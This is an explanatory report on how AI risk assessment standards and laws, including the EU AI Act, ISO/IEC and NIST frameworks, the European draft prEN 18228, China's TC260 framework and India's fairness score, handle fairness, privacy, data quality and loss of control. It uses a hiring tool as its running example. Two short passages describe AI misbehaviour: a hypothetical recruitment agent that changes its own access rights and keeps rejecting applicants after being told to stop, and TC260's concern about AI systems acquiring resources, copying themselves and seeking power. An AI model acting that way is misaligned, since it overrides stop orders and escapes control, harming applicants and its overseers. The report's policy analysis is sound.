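# What AI risk assessments cover: fairness, privacy, data quality and loss of control

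## What an AI risk assessment is and who sets its rules

An AI risk assessment is a structured attempt to work out what harm an artificial intelligence system could do, how likely and how serious that harm is, and whether the risk is tolerable. Companies and public bodies carry out these assessments before they sell or use a system, and often again once it is running. The method comes from older industries such as machinery, cars and medical devices, where manufacturers have long had to list what could go wrong with a product and show that they have dealt with it. It has had to be broadened for AI because much of the harm people expect is not physical, such as a refused loan, a leaked file or a rejected job application.

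Standards bodies, government agencies and legislatures write the rules for these assessments, and they disagree about what an assessor should look for. Some rules cover only whether a system treats groups of people equally. Others also cover privacy, data quality or the risk that people lose control of a very capable model.

### The basic vocabulary

If a software company develops and sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and an employer uses it, the European Union's 2024 AI Act calls the software company the provider and the employer the deployer.

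A hazard is a source of possible harm. One hazard in the hiring tool is its training data. If the software company trained the tool on records of past hires, most of them men, it may mark down applications that mention a women's college. A harm is what happens to somebody as a result, such as a qualified woman getting no interview. The distinction is useful because one hazard can lead to several harms, and a company that removes the hazard prevents all of them.

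Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act defines it the same way in *Article 3* (European Commission). *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes how assessors in established industries apply this idea. They identify the hazards, rate the likelihood and severity of each hazardous situation, and look up the pair of ratings in a matrix, typically three by three or five by five.

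The likelihood level depends on what the assessor decides to count. Suppose the tool misreads one application in a hundred because of an unusual page layout, and the employer receives 10,000 applications a year. The error is unlikely for any single applicant, but it happens to the employer about 100 times a year. Counted that way, it belongs at the top of Pouget and Zuhdi's sample scale, where "very likely" covers anything that happens frequently.

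Severity is harder. Their sample scale comes from health and safety, so "moderate" harm means a minor injury that needs medical treatment, and "negligible" means no injury or passing discomfort. On that scale every wrongful rejection is negligible. An employer would have to write a scale of its own. Say it calls a late reply negligible, the loss of one interview moderate, and the exclusion of a whole group from a job significant. Its matrix might then look like this:

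| | Negligible | Moderate | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely** | Low | Low | Medium |

The skewed training data would land in the top right corner, where the harm is very likely and significant and the risk is high. The software company might then retrain the tool on more balanced records, and the employer might have a recruiter reread the rejected applications. If those measures bring the harm down to "possible" and "moderate", a medium risk remains, which many standards call residual risk.

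The employer decides whether to accept a risk by applying its risk acceptance criterion, a rule it sets before the assessment begins. For example, it might decide to use no tool with a high risk, and to accept a medium risk only when no reasonable measure would lower it further. The rule should come first because an employer that has already seen the results can always write one that the tool passes.

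Assessors have very little to draw on when they decide how much risk of discrimination or privacy harm is acceptable, whereas for a medical device they have clinical literature and long practice. As an illustration with no official standing, Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the European Commission might decide that a consistent 20 percent gap in scores between protected groups calls for further investigation of a job-evaluation tool, and set a much lower threshold for a system that controls access to medical care. They also found that the European standards bodies were reluctant to set any such number, saying they had neither the expertise nor the authority to interpret legislation. Consumer and digital rights groups took a similar view and wanted these decisions to stay within the democratic process.

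Gornet and Maxwell (2024) go further in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, arguing that violations of fundamental rights depend so heavily on context that only a court can establish them, and that no technical standard can certify their absence. If they are right, a matrix cannot settle whether the hiring tool breaks discrimination law, but it may still help the company find a problem before a court does.

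### Laws, standards, frameworks and codes

A law binds everyone within its scope, and authorities can penalise a breach. A standard sets out requirements or guidance that experts have agreed on through a standards body. Nobody has to follow it unless a law or contract requires it, but contracts often do. For example, an employer might buy only from vendors certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI, so vendors that want to sell to that employer must meet the standard.

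A voluntary framework is guidance that a body issues under its own name, without making it a formal standard. A code of practice turns the duties in a law into concrete commitments that companies can sign. The EU has one for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a company signs.

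These are the bodies that matter most for AI risk assessment:

- The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private associations that publish standards for worldwide use. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, had 44 published standards and 48 in preparation by July 2026, according to a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026).
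- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts, for general and for electrical matters respectively. In 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write standards on AI, including those that support the AI Act.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is the best-known voluntary framework in the field.
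- The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that also publishes standards, among them one on the transparency of autonomous systems.
- TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025.
- The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications. In 2023 it issued a standard for rating AI systems on fairness.
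- The Bureau of Indian Standards is India's national standards body and represents the country in ISO.

The people who draft ISO, IEC and European standards come from companies, research institutes and public bodies. They join through their national standards organisation, which charges a membership fee. Gornet and Maxwell note that industry is the largest group in ISO. Companies bring knowledge needed for drafting, but they can also steer the standards towards their own preferences. This influence extends to European standards, because about a third of CEN's publications and almost three quarters of CENELEC's originate in ISO and IEC.

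### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

Since the 1980s, European product legislation has set the goals and left the technical detail to standards. The AI Act follows this pattern for the uses it classes as high-risk, which include hiring. For example, it requires that people can effectively oversee such a system and that its data have "appropriate statistical properties", but it does not specify what either requirement means in practice.

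The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes how a harmonised standard is developed. The Commission first sends the standards bodies a formal request, which for the AI Act named ten subjects, including risk management, dataset quality and human oversight. JTC 21 then drafts the text, and Commission officials attend the meetings only as observers. After CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks it against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

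Once the standard has been cited, authorities must presume that a provider that follows it complies with the law. An authority that doubts this must prove that the provider does not comply. *Article 40*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the presumption to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

That limit matters now because the standards are being finished at different times. The first AI standard to be completed was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering how a provider governs, documents and controls a system over its life cycle. ISO/IEC 42001 already covered similar ground, but the Commission judged its goals and definitions a poor match for the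 Act and requested a new text. The European standards on risk management, bias and datasets were all still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's list. The maker of the hiring tool could therefore obtain a presumption of conformity for its quality management well before it could obtain one for how it deals with bias in the tool.

In theory, a provider can show compliance without using harmonised standards. Gornet and Maxwell think this is nearly impossible in practice, because any other route costs more and takes longer, and because some providers that apply the standards can assess their own systems instead of undergoing an outside assessment. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about Irish building material that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Private associations, where industry is the largest group of participants, therefore write documents that have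 nearly the force of legislation.

EU institutions have started to respond to this. The European Commission's *Article 41* lets the Commission write "common specifications" when standards arrive late or neglect fundamental rights, and these carry the same presumption. In October 2026 it proposed a law on standardisation in general that would guarantee free access to harmonised standards, give small firms and civil society a stronger role in drafting them and, by its own estimate, cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to approve it, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The following month the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are drafted, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission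 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Four kinds of harm

Four kinds of harm recur in these documents, and the hiring tool can illustrate most of them.

The tool would treat groups unfairly if, as in the case already described, it turned down qualified women more often than equally qualified men. It would breach an applicant's privacy if it guessed from a gap in her career that she had been ill and passed the guess to a manager.

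Poor data can harm all groups equally. If the tool uses a five-year-old list of professional certificates, it will score people with a newer certificate as unqualified, whether they are men or women. Skewed data can also cause unfair treatment, so the same hazard may belong under both data quality and fairness.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. This is a small concern for a program that only ranks applications, but a larger one for an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using other software. For example, an agent running an employer's whole recruitment system could change its own access rights during a task and keep sending rejections after the recruiter has ordered it to stop.

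Loss of control is often listed under "systemic risk", a phrase with several meanings. In finance it means the risk that one institution's failure will cause others to fail. Researchers on algorithms sometimes use it for the effects of many organisations relying on the same system, as when fifty employers buy the same hiring tool and all fifty reject the same applicant. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it for the effects of very large online platforms on matters such as elections and public debate.

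The AI Act uses "systemic risk" more narrowly, to mean a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives examples including major accidents, the disruption of critical sectors and the spread of discriminatory content. A purpose-built hiring tool falls outside that definition even if every employer in Europe uses it. From here on, "systemic risk" has the AI Act's meaning unless otherwise noted.

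### Three choices that fix the scope

Whoever writes the rules for an assessment has to decide whose risks count. An employer whose hiring tool misreads 100 applications a year may lose nothing if it still fills its vacancies and nobody sues, but 100 people do not get a fair reading. General risk management standards developed around an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act focuses on risks to the health, safety and fundamental rights of other people.

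The rules must also specify whether the assessor examines a system in use, a model or an organisation. The AI Act partly covers all three. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), it regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. EN 18286 adds a check on the provider's organisation. Results from one level do not carry over to another, since a well-run company can still sell a biased tool. If the tool runs on another company's general-purpose model, tests of that model alone will not show how many women a particular employer invites to interview, and tests of the tool will not show what the model could do with access to other software.

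Finally, somebody has to list the harms, because an assessor can estimate the likelihood and severity only of harms that are on the list. If the hiring tool exposed every applicant's file on the open internet, men's and women's alike, an assessor whose list included only unfair treatment of groups would find nothing wrong.

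## How general risk standards structure the assessment

Most AI risk assessments follow a procedure that ISO designed for risks of any kind, whether at a bank or on a building site. ISO published it as the guideline ISO 31000 in 2009 and revised it in 2018. In 2023, ISO and IEC adapted it to AI in ISO/IEC 23894, which keeps the order of ISO 31000 and adds advice on AI at the steps that need it. Both documents contain guidance but no requirements, so an auditor cannot certify a company to either.

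ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are those of the organisation doing the assessment, and the effect may be good as well as bad. A software company that enters a new market takes a risk in this sense even if nobody can get hurt. The AI Act defines risk more narrowly, as the likelihood and severity of harm, which does not depend on what the company is trying to achieve.

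### The common procedure

The assessor begins with the context, which covers what the system is for, who will use it, which laws apply and what the organisation wants from it. The organisation also sets its risk acceptance criterion at this stage. The maker of the hiring tool would record that employers will use it to rank applicants, that discrimination and data protection law apply, and that the maker will not sell a version with a high risk. ISO/IEC 23894 adds AI-specific points, such as how the public views automated decisions.

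In the identification step, the assessor identifies what could go wrong and why. ISO/IEC 23894 has two annexes to help with this. One lists objectives that an AI system can put at risk, including fairness, privacy, safety, security, good training data and the environment. The other lists sources of risk, such as opaque models, immature technology and a high level of automation. Neither annex has a separate entry for loss of control, although an assessor could raise it under the level of automation. The lists are only examples, so an organisation can add entries or skip those that do not apply.

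Analysis means estimating how likely each event is and what its consequences would be, given the safeguards already in place. The result depends on whose consequences the assessor counts. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 40 women a year, one in a thousand of them brings a claim against the software company, and each claim costs the company €20,000. The company can easily absorb the expected cost of €800 a year (40 × 0.001 × €20,000), but the applicants lose 40 interviews a year.

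ISO/IEC 23894 separates the consequences for the business from those for individuals and for society, so an assessor who follows it would record both the €800 and the 40 interviews. How the company responds to the interviews still depends on whether it has made fair treatment one of its objectives.

In the evaluation step, the organisation compares the results with its criteria. It may decide to do nothing more, treat the risk, study it further, or reconsider the project.

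ISO 31000 lists several ways to treat a risk. The software company could abandon the product, remove the source of the risk by retraining the tool, or make wrongful rejections less likely by having recruiters reread applications. It could also reduce the consequences by offering rejected applicants a quick appeal, buy insurance, or knowingly keep the risk. ISO 31000 also allows for taking more risk to pursue an opportunity, such as selling the tool for a new type of job. Whether insurance helps depends on whose risk is being assessed, because it protects the company's finances but does nothing for a woman who lost an interview.

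Monitoring continues as long as the system runs. A tool that ranked applicants well in January may do worse by June because people have started writing their applications differently, or because an employer has begun using it for warehouse jobs. A third annex of ISO/IEC 23894 links the steps to the stages of an AI system's life, from design to retirement. Throughout, the organisation also keeps records and consults the people who know about the risks or bear them.

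The procedure is flexible enough to handle any of the four kinds of harm, but this flexibility is also its main weakness as a safeguard for people outside the organization using it. Two companies can correctly apply it to the same hiring tool and reach opposite decisions because they started with different objectives and criteria.

### What a management system and an impact assessment add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is meant to stop organisations from assessing risks once and then forgetting about them. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run its AI work. Management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must repeat its risk assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes, audit itself and correct the problems it finds.

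An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls, which are specific measures for matters such as data quality, documentation and the reporting of concerns. A company can leave out a control but must justify this in a document called a statement of applicability. Because the standard contains requirements, outside auditors can certify a company to it. They check whether the company has a process for finding bias in its hiring tool and follows it, but the company decides how much bias is acceptable.

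ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an AI system impact assessment, separate from the risk assessment, of how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. The company must take the results into account in its risk assessment. In the hiring example, managers who might otherwise see only the €800 would also learn about the 40 lost interviews.

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, gives guidance on carrying out such an impact assessment for a single AI system. The assessor documents the system's purpose, data and model, where people will use it and whom it could affect. The assessor then works through benefits and harms under headings such as fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, and considers failures and foreseeable misuse. An employer could foreseeably misuse the hiring tool, for example, by running existing employees' files through it to decide whom to dismiss. The organisation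 can set thresholds in advance for sensitive uses that need closer review and for uses it will not allow.

In Europe, a company can use ISO/IEC 42001, but doing so gives it no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that CEN and CENELEC were considering adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard but did not intend to harmonise it under the Act. The work a company has already done is still useful, since *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, points companies to a mapping between their ISO/IEC 42001 system and their duties under the Act.

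### The NIST framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems from the outset. "Ecosystems" here includes the financial system and supply chains as well as the natural environment. Version 1.0, from January 2023, divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture, and supports the other three functions.
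- **Map** establishes what the system is for, who could be affected and what could go wrong.
- **Measure** covers the tests and other methods, numerical or not, for assessing those risks.
- **Manage** covers which risks to deal with first, how to respond and whether to go ahead at all.

NIST breaks these functions down into 72 outcomes, such as a documented risk tolerance or an evaluation of the system for bias. The functions resemble the steps of ISO 31000, and Map covers both context and identification. But NIST does not prescribe a fixed order after Govern and Map, and an organisation can choose the outcomes that suit it.

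The framework lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: it is valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the rest, since a hiring tool that cannot tell good applicants from bad ones is useless even if it treats them all evenly. NIST also warns that the characteristics can conflict. For instance, when data are scarce, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which may affect its fairness.

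NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, with one general limit. Development and deployment should stop safely if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk, until the organisation can manage the risk. The framework is voluntary, so there is no penalty for breaching this limit.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The profile lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, with suggested actions for each.

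| Risk in the profile | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents confidently |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks and unauthorised use of personal data, or the identification of anonymous people |
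| Environmental impacts | The energy and other resources that training and running models take |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Worse results for some groups or languages, and outputs that become too uniform |
| Human-AI configuration | Overreliance on a system, emotional attachment to it, or unjustified distrust of it |
| Information integrity | False or misleading content on a large scale |
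| Information security | Help for cyberattackers, and attacks on the AI system itself |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works and exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Data, models or software from third parties that nobody has properly checked |

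Loss of control is not among the twelve risks on NIST's list. The closest entry, human-AI configuration, concerns mistakes people make about a system they could still switch off. A draft from April 2024 also included misspecified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems under this heading, but the final definition has neither. NIST explained that it had limited the profile to risks already supported by empirical evidence and had left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The list therefore reflects what NIST considered established in mid-2024, so a company that treats it as complete will overlook any risks that researchers have established since.

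The main framework contains measures that would help against loss of control. Its description of safety mentions the ability to shut down or modify a system that behaves unexpectedly, and one outcome under Manage is a mechanism for deactivating such a system, with people assigned to use it. An employer could apply these measures to its recruitment agent. NIST has also begun separate work on AI agents.

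In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The plan set no deadline and did not itself change the framework, because NIST has to issue any new version.

How much such a revision would change depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The clearest match in version 1.0 is a category under Govern that gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages AI risks. Deleting it would affect who takes part in an assessment. NIST could follow the plan's exact wording and still keep the characteristic "fair, with harmful bias managed", which concerns how the system treats people. In the generative AI profile, the entry on information integrity deals directly with misinformation, and a broad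 reading could also cover the entry on environmental impacts. Anyone working with a later edition should check these passages first, and a contract that refers to the framework should name the version.

### The European draft on risk management

The draft European standard prEN 18228 is based on product safety rather than ISO 31000, which appears in an annex for information only. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, turned down a joint project with ISO and IEC on two key standards for the AI Act, one of them on risk, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). JTC 21 instead wrote its own text, which takes several definitions from ISO and IEC safety guides and one from the standard on risk management for medical devices.

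The draft applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the scope statement reproduced in iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, an entry in an online standards catalogue, the document "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The assessment would therefore focus on the 40 lost interviews and leave out the €800 in legal costs. Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can affect people's health or rights.

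The scope seems to have narrowed during drafting. In February 2026, ETUC still described the draft as covering risks that could affect "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large", but noted that a revised scope was awaiting approval. The scope statement in the May draft no longer mentions effects on organisations, markets or society. To be covered, an effect on society, such as a loss of trust in elections, would now have to count as an interference with somebody's rights.

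#### From hazard to harm

The draft separates four steps in a sequence: hazard, risk scenario, hazardous situation and harm. For the hiring tool, the hazard might be the skewed training records. In the risk scenario, an employer sets the tool to reject everybody below a certain score without a human check. The hazardous situation arises when women apply for the job and the tool scores them. The harm is that a qualified woman loses an interview because of her sex. Separating these steps shows the company where it can intervene. It could fix the records or prevent employers from switching off the human check.

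The table of contents of *Risikomanagement für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, outlines the risk management process. The provider first describes the system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, tests the system and controls the risks. Misuse includes misuse that can result from interaction with other AI systems, so the maker of the hiring tool would have to consider applicants who use chatbots to write their applications. The tests can include trials under real conditions. After the sale, the provider continues to collect information and act on it.

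The draft ranks measures for controlling risks, as is usual in product safety. Under the AI Act's own ranking, a provider should first remove or reduce a risk through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for what it cannot remove, and inform and, where appropriate, train deployers. A warning in the manual that the tool may undervalue women would therefore be a poor substitute for retraining it.

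The provider must evaluate both each residual risk and the overall residual risk, because small risks add up. Suppose the tool has five unrelated faults, and each has a 10 percent chance per year of wrongly excluding a whole group of applicants from a job. A company might accept any one of these risks, but the chance that at least one fault causes such an exclusion in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, which it might well refuse.

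#### Fundamental rights as a kind of harm

Product safety standards usually deal with injuries. The draft extends the definition of harm to any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no loss or distress. According to the text in iTeh, looking at someone's data without consent interferes with their privacy even if nothing further happens. The victim does not have to know about it. If the hiring tool passed on a guess about an applicant's illness, the company could not dismiss the matter by pointing out that she got the job.

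The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may ever limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. Freedom from torture is an absolute right, and privacy is a qualified one. This distinction is hard to fit into a matrix of likelihood and severity. With a matrix, a company can accept a severe harm if it is unlikely enough, which is difficult to defend when the harm violates an absolute right. An informative annex (one that contains no requirements) gives guidance on setting acceptance criteria for interferences with rights and on judging how serious they are.

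Gornet and Maxwell object that only a court can establish a violation of fundamental rights, and their objection applies especially to this part of the draft. A provider can estimate how often its tool will treat men and women differently, but whether the difference is lawful depends on its justification, and the provider is not a neutral judge of that.

#### Acceptance criteria without acceptable levels

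The provider must set objective criteria for which risks it will accept, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels", in line with the European standards bodies' position that they have no authority to set such levels. The draft defines an acceptable risk as one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the provider has to work out what society would tolerate rather than simply follow its own preferences.

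The draft offers some help with this. It requires management to have a policy for setting the criteria. Its definition of consultation includes engaging with the people a system affects, which it describes as helpful in setting the criteria. A company that cannot reach those people directly can consult "proxies", which include advocacy groups, independent experts and ombudspersons. Another annex covers the objective evidence behind the criteria.

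There is a good argument for leaving the levels open, because one number could not suit a hiring tool, an exam grader and a system that controls access to medical care. But two providers of similar hiring tools can then set different limits while following the same standard, and once the Commission has cited that standard, both are presumed to comply with the law. An authority would then have to show that the more lenient limit was unreasonable, with no figure in the standard to compare it with.

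#### Loss of control in the draft

The scope statement does not mention loss of control, but a provider would have to include it where it could injure people or interfere with their rights. The recruitment agent that ignores a stop command would qualify because it continues to reject people. The draft also relies on a companion text, prEN 18229-1, which covers human oversight. However, prEN 18228 concerns AI systems with an intended purpose, so it is poorly suited to assessing what a general-purpose model might do across thousands of products that its developer has never seen.

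### How far the AI Act standards have progressed

CEN opened its enquiry on prEN 18228 on 7 May 2026. At this stage, national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. The Finnish comment period ran from 10 May to 9 July, according to the Finnish standards association SFS (2026), and the German one ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh's catalogue lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. Until the standard is published, the text can still change, and following it brings no legal benefit.

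In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first AI Act standard that the Commission cited in the Official Journal. The Act requires a provider's quality management system to include risk management, so a company that follows EN 18286 needs a risk management process. However, the presumption of compliance that comes from following EN 18286 does not cover the content of that process. prEN 18228 deals with that content.

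The other standards in the group were at various earlier stages when ETUC described them in February 2026:

| Document | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | National comments, May to November 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | With the Commission for review before the enquiry, February 2026 |
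| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | About to go to the Commission, February 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Drafting, with submission to the Commission planned by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Drafting, with submission to the Commission planned by 15 June 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | Enquiry until 10 February 2026 |

According to the European Parliament's research service, all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development on 21 October 2026. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason EU legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in 2026. The duties for hiring tools now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as machinery from 2 August 2028.

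CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it wins enough support at the enquiry. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version of the standard. This saves time, but it means publishing texts with known objections.

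The measure depends on the national bodies agreeing, which they do not always do. The draft of EN 18286 was not approved at its enquiry because too few countries supported it and they represented too small a share of the population. The draft also drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The committee worked through them, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard about five and a half months after the enquiry closed.

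The Commission took another three months to cite EN 18286. If prEN 18228 appears on schedule in March 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the maker of a hiring tool will have the cited standard about five months before the duties begin. That is little time to set acceptance criteria, consult applicants' representatives and test the tool, so a careful company would start from the draft, even though it may have to redo some of the work.

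As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models. It refers developers to the code of practice, but the European Parliament's researchers point out that the code does not carry the presumption of compliance.

### A framework that names loss of control

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework sorts risks into three groups. The first comes from the technology itself and includes biased or unreliable models, poor or illegally obtained training data, and insecure systems. The second comes from the use of AI, for example in cyberattacks or spreading false content. The third consists of wider effects on society, ethics and the environment, such as lost jobs or people's dependence on humanlike chatbots.

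The framework lists loss of control as a risk, and one of its principles combines trustworthy use with preventing loss of control. The concern is that future AI systems could obtain resources, copy themselves and seek power in competition with humans. The proposed safeguards include ways for people to intervene and stop a system in an emergency. The framework also uses "loss of control" to describe the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. In that case the danger is that the wrong people gain this knowledge, even if the AI system is working as its operator intended.

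An appendix to the framework proposes grading AI risks on five levels according to where people use a system, how widely they use it and how capable it is. Capability and scale are useful additions to a matrix of likelihood and severity because they can help assessors identify a powerful system before there are accident records from which to estimate likelihood. However, the grading is an outline, and the framework sets no test for whether people can still control a particular model.

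The framework is not legally binding, but Chinese authorities and standards committees can draw on it when they write binding rules. It also shows that a standards body can list loss of control alongside bias and poor data. NIST and JTC 21 chose differently because of the evidence NIST required and the product law JTC 21 is supporting, not because of anything in the method of risk assessment.

### How each document answers the three scope questions

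| Document | Whose risks count | What the assessor examines | Which harms are listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | The organisation's own, as effects on its objectives | Any activity of the organisation | None |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation's, with separate estimates for individuals and society | The organisation's development and use of AI | Examples including fairness, privacy, data quality and safety |
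| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's, plus those of individuals, groups and society through the impact assessment | The organisation's management system | Examples, from which the organisation chooses |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Those of individuals, groups and society | One AI system and its foreseeable uses | Harms and benefits under headings such as fairness, privacy and safety |
| NIST framework and profile | Those of people, organisations and ecosystems | AI systems, and in the profile also generative models | Failures in seven characteristics, and twelve generative AI risks without loss of control |
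| prEN 18228 | Those of people whose health, safety or rights a system could harm | One AI system, which its provider assesses | Injury and interference with any fundamental right |
| TC260 framework 2.0 | Those of individuals, organisations, society and the state | AI models, systems and their uses | A broad list including bias, data problems and loss of control |

An assessment under any of these documents can cover fairness, and all except ISO 31000 refer to it, either directly or through the right to equal treatment. But none of them sets a numerical limit on how unequally a system may treat two groups.

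## How India's telecom standard rates an AI system for fairness

TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary standard from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), sets out how to test an AI system for unequal treatment and calculate a Fairness Score. A score of 1 means the tests found no gaps between groups.

India's Department of Telecommunications began consulting on a voluntary fairness assessment in February 2022, according to Digital Policy Alert. TEC issued a draft that December and released the final standard on 7 July 2023, as OpenGov Asia (2024) reported. The scoring method comes from *Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022). Co-author Avinash Agarwal is a TEC official who received industry comments on the draft and has co-written later papers about the standard. Much of the published evidence for the method therefore comes from people who helped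 create it.

*Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (Agarwal, Kumar and Nene, 2025) describes three steps: the assessor estimates how prone the system is to bias, chooses the fairness metrics and their thresholds, and tests the system. These steps aren't specific to telecoms, so we can use the hiring tool as an example again. Suppose an Indian telecom operator uses it to decide which applicants to interview.

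### The bias-risk questionnaire

The assessor first fills in a questionnaire that places the system at high, medium or low risk of bias. The result affects how much test data the assessor needs, how varied the data must be and how large a gap is acceptable. "Risk" here is narrower than in a matrix of likelihood and severity, because the questionnaire covers only sources of unfair treatment.

The standard distinguishes three types of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from inequality that the training data reflect, as when most of the past hires on record were men. Technical bias comes from design choices, such as the software company's decision to make the tool penalise career gaps. Emergent bias appears when people use the system in new conditions, as when the operator starts recruiting in a region where schools award different certificates.

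A software tool called Nishpaksh, which researchers built to carry out the standard, shows what the questionnaire can look like in practice. Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, divide it into seven domains:

- the data, including how people collected and labelled them
- the model and how its developer trained it
- the pipeline and infrastructure around the model
- the interface, which may be harder for some groups to use
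- deployment, where real applicants may differ from those in the training data
- the people who oversee the system
- the system as a whole, from an applicant's first click to the final decision

The assessor rates each domain from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high). Under the interface heading, for example, the operator might notice that its application form fails on cheap phones, which would keep poorer applicants from applying. A test of the model's decisions would miss this problem because those people would be missing from the data.

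The answers depend on judgement, and a developer that assesses itself has a reason to choose favourable ones. Because the risk rating influences the thresholds, a developer that underrates its risk may also face an easier test.

### Metrics and thresholds

In the second step, the assessor chooses fairness metrics that suit the use. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the operator, and experienced recruiters have separately judged which of them are qualified. The tool's decisions look like this:

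| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 450 |
| Qualified applicants the tool invites | 380 (76%) | 315 (70%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 550 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool invites | 200 (40%) | 165 (30%) |
| All applicants the tool invites | 580 (58%) | 480 (48%) |

Three common metrics compare these percentages. In the formulas, P is a share of applicants, and the vertical bar means "among". Ŷ = 1 means the tool invites someone, Y = 1 means the person is qualified, and A is 1 for men and 0 for women.

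**Statistical parity difference** compares how often each group gets the favourable outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = 0.58 − 0.48 = 0.10

**Equal opportunity difference** makes the same comparison among qualified people only. The share of qualified people whom the tool invites is its true positive rate (TPR):

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = 0.76 − 0.70 = 0.06

**Average odds difference** also takes in the false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom the tool invites, and averages the two gaps:

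½ × [(FPR for men − FPR for women) + (TPR for men − TPR for women)] = ½ × (0.10 + 0.06) = 0.08

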